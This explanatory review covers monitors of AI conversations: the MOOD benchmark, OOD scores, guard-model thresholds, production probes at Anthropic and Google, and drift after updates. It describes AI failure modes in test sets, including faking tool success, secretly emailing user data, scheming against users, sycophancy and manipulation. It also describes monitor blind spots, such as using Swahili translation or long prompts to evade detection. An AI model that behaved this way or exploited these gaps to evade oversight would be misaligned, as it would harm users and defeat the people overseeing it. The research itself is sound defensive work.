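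With Llama-3 and a 5% limit on false alarms, MTK caught 0.2% of prompts from SAA, an attack that adds an optimised suffix to a fixed template. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious examples with prompts in SAA's format, none of them from the test set, MTK caught every SAA prompt. Replacing the same 200 examples with ordinary malicious prompts made no difference, so the format of the new examples caused the improvement.

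This improvement came with a drop in average recall on the other eleven families, from 79% to 73%. With Mistral, the same replacement lowered recall on SAA from 44% to 32% and on the other families from 47% to 10%. Adding examples of a newly discovered attack can therefore make a detector worse at catching others, so developers need to retest every known family after each change.

### How MOOD keeps failures out of training

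It is hard to test an existing guard model on new failures, because outsiders rarely know everything in its training data. Feng and colleagues avoid this by training their own guard models on a deliberately restricted dataset. Their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), provides 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, plus 533,620 general examples of following instructions. These exclude seven kinds of failure, which appear only in the tests:

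| Failure | What happens in the conversation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user disguises a harmful request, for example with a cipher or a fictional setting | 583 |
| Missing tools | The assistant pretends that a failed or non-existent software tool worked | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | The assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone | 1,488 |
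| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with security flaws | 1,998 |
| Scheming | The assistant plans to harm the user without being noticed | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 |
| Controlling | The assistant steers the user towards harmful behaviour | 1,499 |

The first four sets have unusual prompts. The last three have ordinary prompts and unusual replies, so a monitor that reads only prompts could not detect them. The jailbreak set is the only one that directly tests detection of harmful prompts.

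To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues used a language model to search samples of the training data for each failure. It found jailbreaks in 2.9% of the labelled conversations and controlling behaviour in 7.8%, but the researchers attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes. The lengths of the training and test conversations overlap, so a detector could not succeed just by flagging long ones. The underlying language models' pretraining data may have included text about jailbreaks, but Feng and colleagues argue that guard models learn what counts as unsafe from later training.

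Each monitor's threshold is the score that 1% of the 2,160 familiar safe conversations exceed, so about 22 conversations determine it.

MOOD tested two main OOD scores. One is the average perplexity of the conversation under a language model trained on the safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations at the last token and its activations for safe training conversations. MOOD did not test the energy score or GradNorm.

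To get the combined score $S$, they multiply the OOD score $D$ by a weight $\lambda$ and add the result to the guard model's score $G$:

$$S = G + \lambda D$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives the OOD score more influence. Using the held-out failures to set $\lambda$ would make the test unfair, so Feng and colleagues instead choose the largest value that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations.

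If $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the threshold is 5, a conversation with a guard score of 1 and a distance of 50 gets a combined score of 3.5 and passes. If its distance were 95, the score would be 5.75 and the monitor would flag it. The monitor would also flag a conversation with a guard score of 3 and a distance of 50, for a total of 5.5. It can therefore flag a conversation that is moderately suspicious on both measures, even if neither would be enough alone.

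### What the OOD scores added

The table gives recall for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
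| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

The paper reports that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7% with both OOD scores. Those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, 90.8% of which the guard model caught alone. For the seven held-out failures only, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The largest gain, almost 24 points, was on jailbreaks. This is good evidence that OOD scores can help a guard model catch attacks that were not in its training data. But Feng and colleagues do not break the result down by type of jailbreak. The set includes ciphers as well as fictional framing, so the extra detections could be mostly prompts in strange formats.

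At least one conversation in the jailbreak set also looks harmless. The user asks, in a message formatted as computer data, about disputing a card payment to a makeup shop, and the assistant advises them to be honest. If a detector flagged this conversation because of its format, the test would count that as catching a jailbreak.

The benefit varied with the model. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations:

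| Model | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |

The smallest Qwen model with both OOD scores slightly outperformed the guard model 20 times its size. Feng and colleagues expect the upward trend to continue in larger models. With Gemma, however, both combinations did worse at 27B than at 9B, and using both scores at 27B improved the guard model by only 0.4 points. The researchers suspect their training settings did not suit the largest Gemma model.

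The improvement also depended on the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by 12.2 points when the monitor could flag 2% of familiar safe conversations, but by only 1.2 points when it could flag 0.5%. A service that can tolerate very few false alarms might therefore gain little from adding the distance.

Feng and colleagues also tested language models trained only to follow general instructions, asking them to rate each conversation's safety and their own uncertainty. Gemma 2 9B's safety rating had an average recall of 18.2%, because the model rated some safe conversations so low that the threshold had to be very strict. The uncertainty rating was more useful as an addition to the guard model, raising its average recall from 38.8% to 41.2%.

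### Why some failures stayed hidden

Perplexity averages over every token in a conversation, so a short anomaly can have little effect on it. In one of the missing-tools conversations, the assistant tries to create a gym playlist, receives an error and then tells the user that the playlist is ready. The false claim is only a few words long, and those words would be normal if the tool had worked.

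Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens and the average surprise (negative log-probability) is normally 2 per token. A false claim that raises the surprise of 10 tokens to 8 lifts the average only to 2.15, while flattery that raises the surprise of 100 tokens to 4 lifts it to 2.5. This fits the results, in which perplexity helped with sycophancy but not with deception about tools. A detector could use the most surprising passage instead of the average, but it might still miss a lie in ordinary words.

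To understand the Mahalanobis results, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of the Qwen2.5 32B guard model along the two directions in which they varied most. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near the same line, so the detector did not score them as new. Conversations with insecure code or deceptive tool use lay further away, and the Mahalanobis distance improved recall on them by the largest proportion.

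However, those improvements were small in percentage points. Recall rose from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on missing tools, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. A group of conversations can look separate on a plot even if very few of them exceed a 1% threshold, especially when the plot shows only two of thousands of dimensions.

### More varied training data

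Guard models trained on enough kinds of failure might detect new ones without an OOD detector. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the seven sets to the training data. Two of the sets involve deception about tools, and training on one helps with the other, so a simple comparison would be misleading.

They therefore compared two ways of using the six sets other than the one being tested. In one, they trained six guard models, each with one extra set, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the other, they trained a single guard model on all six sets. If variety itself helps, the single model should do better. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, with the original guard model and both OOD scores for comparison:

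| Failure | Any of six guards | One guard trained on six sets | Original guard with OOD scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 28.4% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 23.5% | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 90.7% | 88.5% | 89.7% |

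The single model did much better on scheming and hidden tool calls but not on most of the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

That conclusion may understate how much training data helps. The comparison favoured the six guard models, because each could flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, or up to 6% together, while the single model was limited to 1%. The single model's average recall on the seven failures was 51.8%, above the original guard model's 39.2% with OOD scores, though much of this came from the similarity between the two tool sets.

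For jailbreaks, the OOD scores were more useful than training on the six other failures. Feng and colleagues did not test how much the scores would add to a guard model already trained on varied data, as commercial guard models are.

### The cost for harmless Swahili conversations

MOOD includes 500 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model based on Gemma 2 9B flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. The threshold still limited false alarms to 1% on familiar English conversations, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

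The researchers then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. False alarms fell to 7.6%, and average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. This correction needs few examples, but the false alarm rate is still far above the 1% target, and developers would have to know in advance, or learn from complaints, which harmless conversations the detector was blocking.

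It is also unclear whether the corrected detector would catch harmful conversations in Swahili. MOOD contains no such conversations, so the unchanged recall applies only to its existing failure sets. The 20 examples may have led the detector to treat Swahili as normal. If so, an attacker could get a harmful request past the detector by translating it into Swahili, and would then only need the guard model to miss it.

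### Comparison with the predicted blind spots

The image experiments suggested several ways in which prompt monitors would fail. MOOD cannot test the predictions about energy and other logit-based OOD scores, but it provides evidence on six others:

| Prediction | Result with MOOD |
|---|---|
| A guard model's features may not reveal a kind of harm missing from its training data. | On Gemma 2 9B, the guard model caught at most 8.5% of tool deception and 1.8% of insecure code, even with OOD scores. |
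| A measure that reveals one kind of failure may be poor for another. | Perplexity raised recall on sycophancy by 8.7 points but lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. |
| Guard models trained on the same data will share mistakes. | Five guard models together had an average recall of 37.1%, compared with 38.8% for one, because their scores were highly correlated. |
| Larger guard models will miss fewer attacks. | Average recall rose with size in both families, but adding OOD scores helped the largest Gemma model less than the middle one. |
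| OOD detectors will block unusual but harmless prompts that the guard model judges correctly. | The guard model accepted all the Swahili conversations, and adding the Mahalanobis distance blocked nearly all of them. |
| Training on one kind of attack will help with similar attacks but not with different ones. | Training on hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, but training on jailbreaks also raised recall on scheming from 37.1% to 57.5%. |

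The last result contradicts part of the prediction, since jailbreaks and scheming have little in common on the surface.

The prediction about missing features also needs a qualification. Training a guard model may have discarded some distinctions that the original language model had learned, but overall it made the activations more useful for detecting new failures. Feng and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distances computed from the last token's activations in both models. Average recall was 44.8% with the guard model's activations and 39.4% with the original model's, compared with 38.8% for the guard model alone.

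## Thresholds, false alarms and changing traffic in deployed monitors

Feng and colleagues could count the false alarms on Swahili because they knew every translated conversation was safe. A company monitoring live traffic has no such labels, and few companies publish what they measure. There appear to be no published results on live chat traffic for energy, gradient-norm or distance-based monitors of harmful prompts.

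The nearest equivalent is a trial at IBM, which runs a platform for building business chatbots. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a score for questions that a chatbot was not built to answer. The further a question is in meaning from the closest training example, the more the score lowers the chatbot's confidence. IBM ran the score on a random 10% of live traffic for months before users saw any effect. For more than 85% of queries, the top confidence changed by less than 10% from the previous method, so the new score was unlikely to disrupt existing chatbots. The trial did not measure how often the score was right, and a question outside a chatbot's scope need not be harmful.

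*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on saved messages to a public chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines, including messages from a real attack by users of the forum 4chan. The Mahalanobis distance classified 99.0% of messages correctly when the off-topic ones came from other subject areas, but only 76.1% of 201 messages from the attack. Even 76.1% may overstate how well it tells on-topic and off-topic messages apart. Three other methods scored exactly 76.6%, which they could have achieved by rejecting every message if 154 of the 201 were off-topic.

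### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Developers have published more about trained classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Both the probe and the classifier were trained on labelled examples, so neither is an OOD detector.

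Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The table compares it with Anthropic's other designs:

| System | Relative computing cost | Live queries refused |
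|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for an earlier system in 2025. But most of that improvement came before the probe was added, and adding it raised the refusal rate slightly. The probe's main benefit was that it used about a fortieth of the single classifier's compute.

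Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic. The live test cannot measure recall, because nobody knows how many harmful queries went unflagged. For evidence on recall, Anthropic relied on recruited testers, who spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The research informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but the published figures come from test sets, some of them built from user traffic. Long prompts caused the most trouble:

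| How the probe combines its scores for each token | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The long harmless prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. Averaging scores across tokens hides a short harmful request in a long prompt, as it does with perplexity, while using the highest token score makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also helped, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

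### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor with 70% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 70 of the 100 harmful prompts, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 0.7% of its alarms are true. If $\pi$ is the harmful share of traffic, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

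$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1 - \pi)}$$

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007% for half the alarms to be true. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare harmful prompts are.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) provides real error rates, from 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. If the same rates applied to the million prompts, the daily totals would be:

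| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 1% | 70 | 9,999 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 98.6% | 7.4% | 99 | 73,993 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% | 46 | 2,000 |

Llama Guard would catch about twice as many harmful prompts as OpenAI's service, with 37 times as many false alarms. The 0.2% false positive rate is imprecise because it is based on only two errors. Even a monitor that made no errors on 1,000 harmless prompts could have an actual false positive rate of up to 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.007% would take about 43,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, far more than most tests of OOD scores on prompts have used.

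### What an alarm triggers

If the monitor in the example blocks every prompt it flags, it blocks 9,999 harmless requests each day to stop 70 harmful ones. A company might accept this for a topic where one answer could lead to mass deaths, but is unlikely to accept it for rude jokes.

If an alarm only triggers a second check, the company can tolerate far more alarms. If the second check confirms 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, 63 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. This assumes that the second check is no more likely to misclassify a prompt when the first has misclassified it, which is optimistic if both learned from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with the classifier worked better.

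An OOD score is easier to defend as the first of two checks than as the only one. If it flags a harmless birthday poem in Base64, a second check that can decode the poem can let it through after some extra computation. But the OOD score may not flag a harmful request in ordinary language, and that request then never reaches the second check. The recall of the pair therefore cannot exceed that of the OOD score. The first check also has to run on every prompt, which rules out the more computationally intensive gradient methods for most services.

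The second check needs spare capacity in case the traffic changes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware detector in which a quick filter selects new programs for a slower test in an isolated environment. The filter sent on 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar tools, but 29.9% of those built with an unfamiliar one. If one new program in 1,000 is malicious, the share needing the slower test rises from about 0.2% to about 30%.

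Human review can handle the fewest alarms. At two minutes each, the original 10,069 alarms would take 42 people a full eight-hour day to review. The 163 left after the second check would take one person less than six hours. Chatbot users expect an answer within seconds, so human review is better suited to deciding whether to suspend an account than to approving individual replies.

### Setting a threshold without examples of the unknown

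Developers usually have no examples of the attacks they most want to catch. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) points out that a new chatbot lacks even a large set of off-topic messages, because nobody has used it yet. Developers therefore usually set the alarm threshold at a score that only a small share of harmless prompts, such as 1%, exceed.

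A threshold set from a small sample of harmless prompts is unreliable. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 200 clean examples to set up a monitor based on Mahalanobis distances. It scores each example with a detector fitted to the other 199, because examples used to fit a detector score as more typical than new ones would. This removes one source of error, but the threshold still depends on which examples happen to be in the sample. If a developer aims for a 1% false positive rate by setting the threshold at the second-highest of 200 scores, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%.

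In the threshold study by Dang and colleagues, whose image monitors included energy, MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, examples of the threat stopped helping once the researchers mixed them with examples of eight other threats, which outnumbered them. For a developer who cannot predict the threat, they recommend using familiar data alone and maximising

$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

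Specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts, and recall is the share of errors that it rejects. The method needs labelled data because it uses the classifier's errors on familiar images as a substitute for unknown failures. In 116 of 864 experiments, maximising F1 produced a monitor that rejected every image.

The g-mean is a poor way to compare monitors when harmful prompts are rare, because it weights recall and specificity equally. A monitor with 90% recall and 90% specificity has a g-mean of 0.90, while one with 70% recall and 99% specificity has a g-mean of 0.83. On the million prompts, the first monitor would catch 20 more harmful prompts but raise about 90,000 more false alarms.

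Google's researchers instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error. They weighted the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the false positive rate on harmless cybersecurity questions. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare and they considered occasional false alarms on cybersecurity questions acceptable.

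To limit false alarms, Anthropic tuned several of its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the first two systems in the table above refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The live rates stayed under the limit in this case, but they still differed considerably from the 0.1% target.

### When the traffic or the model changes

A threshold can become wrong even if nobody attacks the system. Suppose a monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, and Swahili speakers then grow to 2% of its harmless traffic. If it flags 98% of their conversations, as one of the detectors tested by Feng and colleagues did, the overall rate rises to almost 3%. At a million harmless prompts a day, that adds nearly 20,000 false alarms daily, almost all for the new users.

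*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a malware detector trained on three months of data, with a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files. In two of the later months, it flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of them. AUROC never fell below 0.9986, so someone tracking only that figure would have missed the problem. Monthly retraining kept the false alarm rate between 0.03% and 0.19% in all but one month.

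Replacing the language model can also change the false positive rate of a monitor that reads its activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their thresholds, set for a 1% false positive rate, fixed while replacing the underlying models with updated versions. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 main tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these tests.

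If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update then raises every score by one standard deviation, the ranking stays the same, and therefore so does AUROC, but the threshold now flags 9.2% of harmless prompts.

Developers can repair this without new labels by keeping a set of harmless prompts, scoring them with the updated model and choosing a new threshold. In Shire and Kim's first group of tests, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But the stored prompts must still resemble current traffic. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining safety classifiers after every model update, because small simulated changes to embeddings made the classifiers fail badly, but Shire and Kim's results with real updates suggest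 that a new threshold is often enough.

Changes in the harmful traffic are harder to notice, because the number of blocked prompts stays the same when a guard model misses a new kind of attack. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained probes to estimate from Llama Guard's activations how likely each verdict is to be wrong. The system raises an alarm when probable errors become more common than in normal traffic. In simulations, they gradually increased the share of material from a category of harm that the probes had not seen. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%.

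About 420 of the added items would already have arrived by that point. The share is also more than 1,000 times the one in 10,000 assumed above, so this kind of alarm can reveal a large campaign but not a few dangerous users.

### Assistants restricted to one domain

Thresholds are easier to justify when a company can specify what its assistant is for. Dario and colleagues distinguish the conditions under which a system is meant to work from the data its model learned from. Transurban's assistant is meant to answer questions about tolls, so a question about the toll for a horse trailer is within its purpose even if the training data contained no such question. An OOD detector fitted to past questions might reject it, though.

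Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues distinguish whether the assistant's documents can support an answer from whether its policy allows one. Their detectors address only the first question. In one test, a detector accepted 134 of 150 vaccine questions but rejected only 48 of 150 off-topic messages from the 4chan attack. GPT-4o accepted 126 of the vaccine questions and rejected 89 of the off-topic messages, but it took about three seconds per message, while the detector took a small fraction of a millisecond.

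Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a mathematical guarantee for such assistants. Their method, VALID, checks the reply instead of the prompt. It uses a capable general model $L$ and a small guide model $G$ that has learned only from text in the chosen domain. When $L$ writes a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, VALID accepts it only if

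$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where $k$ sets how strict the check is. Otherwise $L$ tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then the assistant declines to answer. An accepted reply must have a probability under $L$ of at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, so with $T$ attempts the chance that the assistant gives that reply is at most

$$2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The guide does not take the prompt as input, so the limit is the same for every prompt, including jailbreaks not yet invented. Suppose $k$ is 5, $T$ is 1 and a reply has 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit is about $10^{-30}$. At 1 in 20 per token, as might happen for a reply about the right subject, the formula gives a number above 1 and imposes no restriction.

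Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with general-knowledge questions as the off-topic set. The setting that best separated the two sets rejected 99% of off-topic replies and 1% of medical ones. Limiting the chance of each off-topic reply in the test set to at most $10^{-5}$ meant rejecting 15% of medical replies. That limit also lowered the score on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge, from 73.4% to 66.7%, and a limit of $10^{-10}$ lowered it to 47.7%. They calculated that a service with ten requests a second would need a limit of about $10^{-9}$ to keep off-topic replies to one a year.

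The guarantee covers each reply separately. There are so many possible off-topic replies that the chance of the assistant giving any off-topic reply at all could be much higher than the limit for a single one. The guide also scores a reply without its context. "Once a year" is a good answer to how often to file a tax report and a bad answer to how often to shower, but a guide trained on tax advice would give it the same score in both cases.

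Staying on topic does not make a reply safe either. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical assistant could give dangerous advice in ordinary medical language. Transurban's assistant would have the same difficulty with the question about muddy number plates, which it should refuse even though it is about tolls.
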